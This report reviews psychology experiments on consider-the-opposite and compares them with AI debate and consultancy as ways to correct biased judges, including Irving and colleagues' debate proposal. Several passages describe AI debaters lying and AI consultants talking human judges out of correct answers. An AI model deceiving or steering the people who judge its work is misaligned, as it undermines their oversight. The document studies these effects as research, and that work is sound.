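# Self-generated and opponent-supplied counterarguments as ways to correct a biased judge

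## The question, and what counts as correcting a judge

The question is whether an opponent's arguments correct a biased judge as well as the judge's own counterarguments would. In this report, a judge is any person or AI model that hears arguments and gives a verdict. Judges often lean towards one answer before they have heard everything. Two old remedies are to have someone else argue against that answer, as courts do, and to have the judge think of arguments against it. Psychologists have studied both, mostly in separate experiments. AI researchers have built on the first by having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge.

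Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's $1,200 deposit because of a large stain on the floor, and an arbitrator has to decide whether that was allowed. The landlord speaks first, with photographs and a repair bill, and by the end the arbitrator leans towards yes (answer A). In one version of the hearing, the tenant then replies that the stain came from a leak in the flat upstairs, which he reported in March. In another, the arbitrator has to write down three reasons why A may be wrong before she hears anyone else. She might write that floors wear out anyway, that the photographs have no dates, and that the bill looks high.

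Either way, she gets a counterargument, a reason against her current leaning. The tenant's counterargument is opponent-supplied, and the three she writes herself are self-generated. The instruction to write them is a form of consider-the-opposite, a technique that *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) found to correct bias better than telling people to be fair and unbiased.

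The judge's leaning may have little to do with the merits of the case. If she would have sided with the tenant after hearing the same two speeches in the opposite order, her verdict shows an order effect, a change caused only by the sequence of the arguments. A framing effect is a change caused only by how the case is described. For example, her verdict might depend on whether she reads that the landlord "kept the tenant's savings" or "recovered the cost of repairs", even though both summaries describe the same facts.

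### Debate and consultancy

The AI version of the tenant's reply goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018). *AI safety via debate* proposes a way to train AI systems on human approval once humans can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Two AI agents play a zero-sum game in which each answers a question and they then take turns making short statements. A human decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

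Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The human judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob then answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply raises a fact the judge had not thought of. The debaters don't list every consideration, but Irving and colleagues argue that strong players will pick out one decisive line of argument, and that this line is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue, much as a single game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was best.

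They back this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Replace the human with a simple checking procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows manageably with the size of the question. Working alone, *H* can settle the class of problems called P. With one adviser who supplies a proof for *H* to check, it can settle NP. Add an opponent and the condition for a yes becomes

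∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

which reads: for question *q* there is some argument *x* such that, whatever reply *y* the opponent makes, *H* still says yes. With polynomially many turns and perfect play, debate reaches PSPACE, which contains both of the other classes and which most computer scientists believe to be far larger. The formula is also a neat statement of what an opponent is for. The judge does not have to find *y*. Under consider-the-opposite she does, and a judge who could reliably find the best reply to every argument would hardly need an opponent.

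Irving and colleagues' only quantitative experiment involved no people. The judge was an image classifier that was given six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. The honest program won 88.9% of the time. The classifier made mistakes, but not because it wanted a particular answer.

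People have wishes and prior opinions, so Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the human already accepts, Bob may be unable to persuade the human otherwise. They listed better instructions, practice and majority votes as possible remedies. They also cited a finding that people less prone to belief bias were better at generating alternative versions of an argument's premises, which is close to the skill that consider-the-opposite requires. A follow-up essay, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), describes debate as an amplifier that makes judges less biased if they will drop a bias once someone exposes it, but more biased if they welcome whatever supports it.

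Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In most experiments that answer is right half the time. Debate has often worked better than consultancy with human judges, though Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, got mixed results with models as judges. When the consultant argues against the judge's first answer, consultancy is the purest case of an opponent-supplied counterargument, because nobody argues for the judge's side.

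### What a bare comparison mixes together

Suppose a hundred arbitrators hear the tenant, a hundred others write three counterarguments of their own, and more of those who heard the tenant change their minds. This would not be enough to show that opponents correct judges better than reflection does, because the groups differ in at least five ways.

One difference is who supplies the counterargument. The tenant wants his money back, and the arbitrator can dismiss his argument for that reason, which psychologists call source derogation. She may also feel pushed and hold her view more firmly, which they call reactance. Neither response makes much sense when she listed the counterarguments herself. But the tenant's self-interest is also informative. He had every reason to look for the best argument available, so if his best is weak, that counts in the landlord's favor. If the arbitrator comes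 up with three weak reasons herself, it may only be because she didn't try very hard.

She also wrote the three reasons herself but only listened to the tenant. If producing an argument persuades people more than receiving it does (self-persuasion), her list has an advantage unrelated to its content. Experimenters can isolate this effect with a yoked design, in which one person receives exactly the arguments that another person produced, so that only the act of producing them differs.

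The arguments also differ in quality. The tenant knows about the leak, which the arbitrator could not have discovered by reflection. Irving and colleagues designed debate for situations where the debaters know more than the judge. So a result in favour of the opponent may only confirm the undisputed point that informed arguments beat uninformed ones.

The target of a counterargument matters too, and here self-generated counterarguments may have the advantage. The tenant answers the landlord's speech, but the arbitrator may lean towards the landlord because she once rented out a flat herself and got it back in ruins. Nobody has mentioned this, and only she can argue with it, if she notices it at all. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* reports an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science in which the layperson judging it misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The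 misunderstanding would have been easy to fix, but the honest debater never learned what the judge was thinking. In a later debate the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. These are two anecdotes about different questions, but the failure in the first is easy to recognise.

The last difference is timing. The arbitrator writes her reasons while her leaning is fresh and before the other side has spoken. The tenant speaks last, which may be an advantage in itself. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran AI debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions with a language model as judge. When the debaters spoke in sequence, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings of models. Part of that advantage is surely that the second speaker can attack the first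 speaker's latest argument, while nobody can answer the final speech. An opponent who replies second gets this advantage regardless of any other benefit of having an opponent.

Researchers do not always distinguish the two methods. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had GPT-4 write arguments for both possible answers to each question and showed them to half of their participants, citing Lord and colleagues as the precedent. The comparison is partly fair, because Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite through their materials as well as their instructions, but someone who reads two finished arguments has not had to produce either one.

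Judges also argue with themselves unasked. An attentive arbitrator may wonder about the undated photographs while the landlord is still talking, and her doubt is a self-generated counterargument even though nobody told her to look for one. A control group that isn't told to consider the opposite therefore still generates some counterarguments, and the experiment measures only what the instruction adds to them. For a careful judge, that may be very little. The tenant's speech can also prompt her to think of her own reasons, which then account for some of the opponent's effect. And the instruction guarantees only that she writes something, so she can satisfy it with three reasons she doesn't believe.

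### Four measures of correction

When experimenters know the right answer, accuracy is the obvious measure of correction. They ask judges for a verdict before and after the intervention and count how many are right each time. Without the first verdict, they can't tell whether the arguments corrected a judge or the judge already knew the answer.

Movement, meaning whether the judge changed her mind, is easier to record than correction because it needs no answer key, but it is a poor guide to correction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In 223 of the consultancy sessions, the AI consultant argued against the judge's first answer. Going by the published percentages, the judges switched sides in about 133 of those sessions,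 or 60%. Their accuracy nevertheless fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, because the consultant talked about 71 judges out of a right answer and about 62 out of a wrong one.

The arithmetic behind this applies to any method of making judges doubt themselves. Let *p* be the share of judges who start out right on a true-or-false question, *c* the share of wrong judges who switch, and *h* the share of right judges who switch. Then

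change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *ph*

and accuracy rises only if *c*/*h* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). In those 223 sessions the wrong judges switched about 1.47 times as often as the right ones, which sounds like a healthy preference for truth. But with 62.8% of judges right at the start, the ratio had to exceed 1.69. A judge who begins 80% accurate needs a ratio above 4. The better the judge, the more selective a counterargument has to be before it does any good, and this holds for her own three reasons as much as for the tenant's reply. Across the whole study, judges changed their answers more often under consultancy than under debate, and only debate raised overall accuracy.

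Verdicts also come with more or less confidence, and calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of all the verdicts that a well-calibrated judge gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. An intervention can improve calibration without changing a single verdict. If the arbitrator goes from 95% sure of A to 65% sure, and cases like this one turn out to be close, she has become a better judge even though she still finds for the landlord. A common score is the Brier score, the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated confidence as a fraction and *o* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a judge who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Rahman and colleagues report 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so the consultancy judges would have scored better by professing total ignorance. (The Brier score also rewards being right, so it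 is not a pure measure of calibration.)

Order and framing effects can be measured without an answer key, which accuracy and calibration both require. An experimenter can give the same speeches to two groups of arbitrators in opposite orders and subtract one group's rate of A verdicts from the other's. The order of the speeches should not affect the verdict, whatever the right answer is, so a method that shrinks the gap has removed some bias. To measure a framing effect, the experimenter varies the description instead of the order. In AI debates where both sides write each round's arguments at the same time, the experimenter can swap the order freely. In a sequential debate, the second speech replies to the first and would make no sense before it, so the experimenter has to run the debate again with the other side opening.

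For questions of value, we have to rely on this measure. Suppose the parties agree that the tenant noticed the leak and said nothing because his mother was dying that month, and the question is whether he should lose the deposit. There may well be a right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests thinking of it as the answer a person would give with full knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out to them, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. But experimenters have no way to look up that answer and score verdicts against it. Measuring whether the judge's verdict moved doesn't help either, because without a known answer nobody can say which direction is an improvement.

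People can often agree on what should not affect a judgment. The essay's example is an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to real employers, randomly giving each a White-sounding or African American-sounding name. The name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name, so one could test whether a few steps of debate reduce the gap in replies. Irving and colleagues had already proposed a similar test in 2018, when they wondered whether arguments could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They suggested choosing a subject on which people answering alone tend to be biased and seeing how the bias changes as the debate gets longer.

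A small order or framing effect is weaker evidence than a high accuracy score, because an arbitrator who always finds for landlords shows no order effect at all. Carro and colleagues (2025) found that their model judge picked the same side of a given dilemma in about 85% of repeated debates, and took this as a sign that its prior opinions determined much of the outcome. It is sensible to also change something that ought to matter, such as whether the tenant reported the leak, and check that this affects the verdict. People still have to agree on which details are relevant. The applicant's name clearly isn't, but two reasonable arbitrators could disagree about whether the tenant's dying mother is a relevant fact or just a sympathetic way of framing the story.

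## What theories of persuasion and reasoning predict

Some psychological theories favour counterarguments from an opponent, and others favour the judge's own reflection. The theories are mostly compatible because they describe different ways a good counterargument can fail to correct her. She may give too little weight to an opponent's argument, even though it reaches her complete. She has less reason to resist counterarguments she thought of herself, but she may not think of the ones that matter.

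### A model with two losses

Let *s* be the force of the tenant's argument, meaning the weight that a well-informed and impartial arbitrator would give it. The actual arbitrator discounts a fraction *d* of that force, so the argument moves her by (1 − *d*)*s*. Working alone, she finds only a fraction *g* of the force, but she doesn't discount what she finds, so she moves by *gs*. Her own counterarguments therefore move her further when

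*g* > 1 − *d*

Suppose the arbitrator leans towards the landlord by 6 points and the tenant's argument is worth 10. She changes her verdict only if something moves her by more than 6 points. These numbers and those below are invented.

| Invented case | *g* | *d* | Her own reasons move her by | The tenant moves her by | What changes her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case turns on the leak, and she trusts the tenant | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 9 | Only the tenant |
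| The objections are fairly obvious, and she trusts him somewhat less | 0.7 | 0.2 | 7 | 8 | Either |
| The objections are fairly obvious, and she distrusts him | 0.7 | 0.5 | 7 | 5 | Only her own reasons |
| The case turns on the leak, and she thinks he is lying | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 | Neither |

In the last row, the judge's own reasons have more effect than the opponent's, but she still lets the landlord keep the deposit. An experimenter who counted only changed verdicts would find no difference between the methods in that case.

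*s* measures how far the tenant's speech should move the arbitrator, which may differ from how strong it sounds. Suppose he exaggerates, so that his speech sounds like 15 points when it deserves 10. If she discounts it by a third, she has moved the right amount and her *d* is zero. If she takes him at his word, she has moved too far and her *d* is −0.5. *g* can also exceed 1, because she may notice a bias of her own that the tenant's speech didn't address.

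### Why an opponent's argument loses force

In the 1960s most researchers assumed that a message persuades people to the extent that they learn and remember its arguments. Greenwald (1968), in *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change*, pointed out that the evidence for this was poor and proposed what became cognitive response theory. On this account, a message prompts the listener to recall her own related knowledge, feelings and opinions. She rehearses these thoughts while she decides whether to agree, and the thoughts are what change her attitude. If they mostly support the message, it persuades her. If she mostly argues against it in her head, she can end up further from the speaker's position than she started, which psychologists call a boomerang effect.

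In one of Greenwald's experiments, three groups read the same twelve arguments about American foreign aid, six for and six against. One group memorised the arguments in favour, another the arguments against, and the third all twelve. People who memorised one side recalled an average of 3.0 arguments from it and 0.3 from the other, yet the three groups' opinions didn't differ. So memorising the tenant's case would not be enough to make the arbitrator believe it.

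The evidence that people are persuaded by their own thoughts is weaker. Greenwald's student Robert Love had 68 people read a message with three main arguments and write a one-sentence reaction to each. With earlier opinions controlled for, these reactions correlated with later opinions at .52 on average, while memory of the arguments correlated at only .03. But Love measured later opinions by asking people to list their thoughts on the topic, and many listed the reactions they had just written, so some of the .52 correlation probably comes from people repeating themselves.

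In cognitive response theory, the judge's own thoughts are what change her opinion, so strictly both methods work by the same route, even though the theory seems to favour self-generated counterarguments. Consider-the-opposite asks for the useful thoughts directly, while an opponent has to provoke them, and *d* depends on how much the judge argues back in her head. A clever opponent can make her argue back less. In another of Greenwald's experiments, a message that admitted the opposing arguments, and answered them where possible, produced more favourable opinions than a one-sided version, though only 28 people read it. If the tenant begins by agreeing that the stain is large and the repair was expensive, the arbitrator has fewer silent arguments to make for the landlord.

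The judge can also dismiss her opponent without considering the argument. Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011) explains that when someone we trust contradicts our beliefs, we have to lower either our trust in the speaker or our confidence in the belief, and we usually do whichever is easier. Lowering our trust is called source derogation, and it is easy when the speaker is a stranger who wants $1,200. *Giving Debiasing Away* (Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield, 2009) adds a reason unrelated to money. Most people assume that they see the world as it is, which psychologists call naive realism, so they tend to see anyone who disagrees as lazy or irrational. A judge who thinks this way will discount even an opponent with nothing to gain.

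An argument can partly overcome a listener's distrust of the speaker. Mercier and Sperber say the speaker starts from things the listener already accepts and shows that the conclusion follows, so the listener doesn't have to take the speaker's word for it. If so, *d* varies across the tenant's claims. The arbitrator can see for herself that the photographs have no dates, but she has to take the tenant's word that he reported the leak in March, unless he kept the email. The discount would then be largest for the opponent's private information, which she could never have supplied herself.

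According to Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, published in 1966, people value the freedom to make up their own minds and want it back when pressure to choose one option threatens it. The easiest way to show that they still have it is to stick with the other option. This can happen even when nobody doubts the speaker's honesty. An arbitrator who merely ignores the tenant stays where she was (*d* = 1), but one who resents being told what to think may move towards the landlord, which pushes *d* above 1.

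A boomerang effect can also occur without reactance, because people who search an unwelcome argument for flaws can find so many that they end up surer than before. The instruction to write three counterarguments also puts pressure on the arbitrator. She may resent it less than the tenant's demands, but reactance theory doesn't guarantee this.

### Whether producing an argument adds force

In the model, the judge's own arguments get full weight, but theories of self-persuasion imply that they may get more. Elliot Aronson argued in 1999 that people resist direct persuasion partly because they know someone else is trying to change them, whereas in self-persuasion they feel the reasons for changing are their own. If producing an argument multiplies its effect by *m*, the condition becomes *mg* > 1 − *d*. With *m* = 1.5, an arbitrator who thinks of half the tenant's arguments moves as far as one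 who hears all of them and discounts them by a quarter.

*Self-Persuasion*, published in the *American Economic Review*, offers some support for this from field experiments at international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Arguing for a side shifted the debaters' factual beliefs towards it and made them more confident in it, though the effects were smaller than in laboratory studies. The debaters were experienced and knew that their sides had been assigned at random.

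But the extra persuasion that comes from producing an argument oneself does not always improve the verdict. The organisers assigned sides at random, so the debaters were no more likely to be arguing for the truth than against it, yet they still persuaded themselves. If the arbitrator's first leaning is correct, arguing against it herself makes her more likely to abandon it.

The same problem can arise when nobody assigns a side. In *Self-persuasion via self-reflection*, Wilson found that people who try to explain why they feel as they do often think of reasons that imply a different attitude, and then adopt that attitude. Mercier and Sperber cite experiments, some by Wilson's group, in which people who had to give reasons for a choice were less satisfied with it later. The reasons that come to mind may just be the ones that are easy to put into words.

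### What a judge can find on her own

The size of *g* depends first on the judge's memory. According to the selective accessibility account, people base a judgment on whichever relevant facts come to mind, which may be a small part of what they know. An arbitrator who asks herself whether the landlord was entitled to the money will recall facts that support a yes, such as those about the last tenant she saw wreck a floor. Those facts are then easier to recall again, and she treats them as a fair sample of what she knows. When she considers the opposite, she asks herself a different question, so different facts come to mind.

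This is a good explanation of how the instruction could work, but it gives only limited support to self-generation. The arbitrator can recall that floors wear out because she already knows it, but no question will make her recall the leak, which she doesn't know about. And if the tenant reminds her that floors wear out, the fact comes to mind just as surely as if she had thought of it herself.

Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, extend the idea well beyond memory. They propose that many biases psychologists have studied separately arise in the same way, from a prior belief and a tendency to process information in ways that fit it. The tendency affects what people notice and remember, how they evaluate it and what they look for next, and people show it even on questions in which they have no stake. It can also lead them to discredit an inconvenient source. Low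 *g* and high *d* would then have the same cause, and an arbitrator who can't think of objections would also find fault with the ones the tenant raises.

Oeberst and Imhoff conclude that the direction of thinking matters more than the amount, since a biased person who thinks for longer may only collect more support for her view. Lilienfeld and colleagues instead describe the purpose of debiasing as a shift from fast, automatic thinking to slow, controlled thinking. If slowing down were enough, telling people to "think carefully" should work about as well as telling them to "think of reasons why you may be wrong". Lord and colleagues found that asking people to be fair reduced bias less than asking them to consider the opposite, which fits Oeberst and Imhoff's view better.

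Their theory also changes the target of a judge's counterarguments to the belief behind the bias, such as the assumption that one's own experience is a reasonable guide to other people's. The arbitrator would ask herself whether the flat she once got back in ruins is any guide to this one. The tenant can't ask this for her, so the theory favours self-generation, provided the judge can identify the belief that is misleading her. Most people are bad at this because they mistake beliefs they have never questioned for facts.

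The best case for the opponent comes from Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory. They argue that humans evolved reasoning mainly to exchange arguments, so that speakers can convince listeners who don't simply trust them and listeners can learn without falling for lies. People should be poor at finding objections to their own claims, because those objections don't help them convince others. They should be much better at telling other people's strong arguments from weak ones, which helps them decide what to believe. In the model, both *g* and *d* are low.

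Several of the experiments they review support the first half. In a well-known game, the experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule, and players test their guesses about the rule by proposing other triples. Fewer than one in ten players managed to try to prove their own guesses wrong, even when told to. More of them tried when the guess supposedly came from someone else. Mock jurors also had little trouble finding arguments against a verdict that wasn't theirs. So people seem able to find objections but fail to use that ability on their own views. An arbitrator might do better if she had to criticise a colleague's draft decision that matched her own leaning.

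Mercier and Sperber support the second half with evidence from group discussion. The success rate on a card puzzle rose from about 10% for people working alone to 80% in groups, and the transcripts show that most members changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them. But the puzzle had a logical answer that one member could demonstrate to the others, and nobody gained by misleading the group. Mercier and Sperber say that arguing works best among people who disagree but share an interest in the truth. A landlord and a tenant don't share that interest, and neither do two AI debaters in a zero-sum game.

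The theory also has to explain biased assimilation, the tendency to rate evidence as stronger when it supports what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both rated a study as worse when it went against their view, although the studies' methods were almost identical. This looks like poor evaluation, but Mercier and Sperber reply that the participants weren't really evaluating, because they already had an opinion and were producing arguments to defend it. They may be right, but then the theory gives much less reason to expect that counterarguments will correct a biased judge. She has a leaning by definition, and if any leaning turns a listener into an advocate, *d* will be high in exactly the cases where she needs correcting.

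Whether the theory favours the opponent therefore depends on how committed the judge is. An arbitrator who formed her view ten minutes ago may still listen to find out who is right. Mercier and Sperber expect the bias to grow once a person has stated her opinion, because she then has to justify it. Experimenters need a first verdict to measure correction, but asking for it may raise *d*.

According to the metacognitive account, people draw conclusions from how easily thoughts come to mind as well as from the thoughts themselves. If the arbitrator has to find ten objections and gets stuck after four, she may decide that there can't be many and that she was right. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker proposed this in *When Debiasing Backfires* to explain why people who listed ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the outcome had been predictable.

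In the model, *g* can then fall below zero. Suppose her four objections are worth 2 points, but she counts the difficulty of finding them as 3 points for the landlord. She has moved 1 point the wrong way, and *g* is −0.1. An opponent who supplies the objections spares her this difficulty. Asking her for fewer objections does too, which may be a reason to ask for only three. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports that the backfire did not occur when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. An arbitrator who knows nothing about plumbing might therefore be less prone to it than one who considers herself an expert.

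### Evidence that would separate the theories

Several theories are about the same quantity, so a result showing only that one method beat the other would not rule out most of them. For each theory, the table gives a more specific result that would count against it.

| Theory | Quantity | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive response | *d* | An opponent's weak arguments persuade no better when the judge is too distracted to argue back |
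| Source derogation | *d* | Judges give an argument the same weight whether it comes from an opponent or a neutral expert |
| Reactance | *d*, possibly above 1 | Forceful and gentle wordings of the same argument work equally well |
| Self-persuasion | *m* | People who receive an argument move as far as the people who wrote it |
| Selective accessibility | *g* | Consider-the-opposite changes verdicts without changing which facts judges recall |
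| Belief-consistent processing | *g* and *d* | Consider-the-opposite repeatedly fails to reduce biases that rest on a prior belief |
| Argumentative theory | low *g*, with low *d* for open-minded judges | Judges find as many flaws in their own verdict as in someone else's |
| Metacognitive account | *g*, possibly below 0 | Bias keeps falling as judges have to list more counterarguments, however hard they find it |

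Yoked experiments are the natural test of self-persuasion, but they can't show which method works better in practice. They hold the arguments constant, which removes *g*, the difference in strength between the opponent's arguments and the judge's own. Judges could be much more persuaded by arguments they wrote themselves, and real opponents could still be much more effective because they know relevant facts that the judge doesn't. To estimate *g*, an experimenter could ask impartial readers to compare the strength of the judge's list and the opponent's speech without telling them who wrote which.

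*d* is hard to measure because a judge who barely changes their mind may not be discounting anything. Suppose the tenant produces evidence that is four times as likely to exist if the landlord is wrong as if he is right. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, an arbitrator who was 50% sure of the landlord's case should drop to 20%, while one who was 95% sure should drop only to about 83%. Both give the evidence the same weight and differ only in how sure they were beforehand. Oeberst and Imhoff stress that in their own account, by contrast, the prior belief changes how people read the evidence itself. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to record how sure the judge was beforehand, or give equally confident judges the same argument attributed to different people.

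## Experiments in which judges produce the opposing case themselves

People often leave opposing points out of an argument even when they have just read them. Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, asked 86 students to write an essay for or against a rule requiring everyone at their university to study mathematics for two years. Almost all of the students disliked the idea. They could first read sixteen short web pages, eight for each side, and most read nearly all of them. Yet 40% of the essays didn't mention any point from the other side, even to rebut it.

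The students mostly dropped the opposing material while taking notes. Among those who knew their side in advance and could read as they pleased, 42% wrote down nothing from the other side, compared with 4% of everyone else. When students were asked for "a balanced understanding of the issue", the share of one-sided essays fell from 50% under the ordinary instructions to 28%. All of that improvement came from students arguing against the rule, the side they would have taken anyway. Their share fell from 56% to 11%, while the share among students who had to defend the rule stayed at 43%.

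These percentages don't measure how often judges overlook objections, because an essay writer is supposed to persuade, whereas an arbitrator is supposed to find out who is right. The psychologist David Perkins came closer to measuring this by studying everyday reasoning. According to Wolfe and Britt's summary, more intelligent people produced more arguments for their own side but hardly any more for the other. Perkins also found that high school, university and even a debating class did little to change the proportion of arguments for each side, although Toplak and Stanovich later found that the imbalance shrank with years of education. If Perkins is right, a more intelligent arbitrator who leans towards the landlord will think of more reasons to agree with him but hardly any more reasons to doubt him.

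### Confidence in quiz answers

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested whether people judge their own knowledge better when they have to write down reasons they might be wrong. They used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. The main analysis covers 68 people, who answered ten questions this way and then ten more for which, before choosing, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason.

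With the ordinary method, people got 62.9% of the questions right and were 72.0% confident on average, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With the slower method, which had them list reasons, they got 66.9% right and were 69.7% confident, a gap of 2.8 points. Their Brier score improved from 0.246, barely better than saying 50% every time, to 0.209. The increase in right answers accounted for nearly two thirds of the reduction in overconfidence, but it was not statistically significant on its own, whereas the fall in confidence was. The experiment is therefore better evidence that listing reasons lowers people's confidence than that it makes them more accurate.

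The first experiment also can't isolate the effect of the counterarguments, because people listed reasons on both sides. In a second experiment, Koriat and colleagues had 200 new volunteers choose an answer first and then write one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. The calibration error in the table is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, so zero is perfect.

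| What people wrote | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons | Calibration error without reasons | Calibration error with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reason for their answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One reason against it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Of these changes, only the fall in calibration error after people wrote an opposing reason was statistically significant. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. That result is also evidence against the idea that any extra effort would have helped.

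The last row is harder to interpret. Koriat and colleagues treat it as a surprising failure, and they noticed that the objections in this group often just qualified the supporting reason. If the arbitrator writes "the photographs show a large stain" and then "though photographs can exaggerate", she has hardly considered the tenant's case. But the calibration error fell by 0.006 in this group, the same amount as in the group that wrote only objections, so the table alone is weak evidence that one instruction works and the other doesn't. A follow-up makes the failure more believable, because another 44 people wrote one reason for each answer before choosing and their calibration didn't improve.

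Some people also found it hard to object to their own answers. Of the 66 people who had to write a reason against, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour. Koriat and colleagues left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement was still significant when they were included. In the earlier model's terms, *g* (the share of the opposing case that a judge finds on her own) was close to zero for one person in six, even though the task required only one objection.

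The strength ratings from the first experiment give the technique less support. Confidence correlated at .66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but at −.02 with the strength of the first reason against it. People who wrote a strong objection were therefore about as confident as people who wrote a weak one. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for objections lowers confidence generally, while people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers they are surest of. If so, the instruction works more as a reminder to be modest than by making people weigh the objections. That helps overconfident people, such as these volunteers, but it would worsen calibration on very easy questions, where people tend to be underconfident.

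### Ratings of evidence and the price of a car

Lord and colleagues studied different biases in two experiments with 150 participants. In one, people evaluated new evidence on a social issue, which risks biased assimilation. In the other, they tested an impression of someone's personality, which risks looking only for confirming evidence. The experimenters used both instructions and materials to draw attention to the opposite possibility, and in both experiments this reduced bias more than telling people to be fair. The fairness instruction made it more obvious what the experimenters wanted, so a wish to please them doesn't easily explain the difference.

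An arbitrator who follows the instruction has to find the opposing possibility herself, whereas the materials draw her attention to it, which is part of what an opponent does. Lord and colleagues nevertheless treat the instruction and the materials as two ways of inducing the same strategy. If they are right, the benefit comes from having the opposite in mind, and how the judge came to think of it matters less. In that case, the experiments support the consider-the-opposite strategy but don't show that self-generated counterarguments work better than opponent-supplied ones.

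Mussweiler and Strack (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the technique on experienced professionals. Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered, even one they know is random. In earlier experiments, neither prizes for accuracy nor explicit warnings about the direction of the bias had worked.

An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a dent in it to 60 mechanics and dealers, 51 of whom had spent more than ten years in the trade. He pretended to want to know whether the car was worth repairing. He told some of the experts that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and others about 5,000. He asked whether that was too high or too low, and then asked for the expert's own estimate. Half of the experts first had to give reasons against his figure.

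Experts who gave no arguments valued the car at 3,563 marks on average after hearing the high figure and 2,520 after the low one, a gap of 1,043 marks. Those who argued against the figure gave averages of 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347 marks, which is two thirds smaller. That is a large effect for one extra question, although each of the four groups had only 15 experts.

However, the experimenter introduced the extra question by saying that a friend of his had called the figure too high (or too low), so these experts had heard a dissenting opinion, without reasons, that the other experts hadn't. Some of the reduction may come from this opinion, which is something an opponent would supply. The best evidence that the experts' own arguments mattered is that those who thought of more arguments against the high figure gave lower estimates. But this correlation (−.39) fell just short of statistical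 significance, and there was no reliable correlation for the low figure.

Mussweiler and Strack ran a second study without the friend. In it, 31 students estimated the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine, the opposition leader, would be a candidate. The students first compared each chance with 20% or 80%, figures supposedly produced by something like a wheel of fortune. One group then listed three arguments that the event would happen, another listed three that it wouldn't, and a third listed none. The estimates shifted in the direction of the arguments whichever anchor the students had seen, but the arguments did not significantly change the size of the anchoring effect.

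Students who saw 80% and argued that Kohl would lose were considering the opposite, as were those who saw 20% and argued that he would win. Without arguments, students who saw the high number gave estimates 0.76 standard deviations above those of students who saw the low one. Arguing against the number they had seen more than cancelled this bias, leaving the high-number estimates 0.38 standard deviations *below* the low-number ones. The size of this reversal is very uncertain because each group had about ten students, but overcorrection is natural when people are pushed away from their first thought and nothing shows them where to stop. Three arguments may have been too many. Mussweiler and Strack describe an experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which a single reason against the anchor was enough to eliminate its effect.

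Mussweiler and Strack warn in a footnote that a judge who wrongly suspects herself of bias can make an accurate judgment worse by considering the opposite.

### Order and framing

Mumma and Wilson (1995), in *Procedural Debiasing of Primacy Anchoring Effects in Clinical-Like Judgments*, studied primacy, the tendency for information to have more influence when it comes early than when it comes late. In tasks that resembled a clinician's, participants reviewed a series of cues about a person, rated the person's personality and predicted how he or she would behave. The primacy effect was of medium size. In the consider-the-opposite procedure, participants sorted the cues by how diagnostic they were, meaning how well each one separated the possible conclusions. This corrected the bias from a single early cue, but taking notes on each cue before judging worked about as well.

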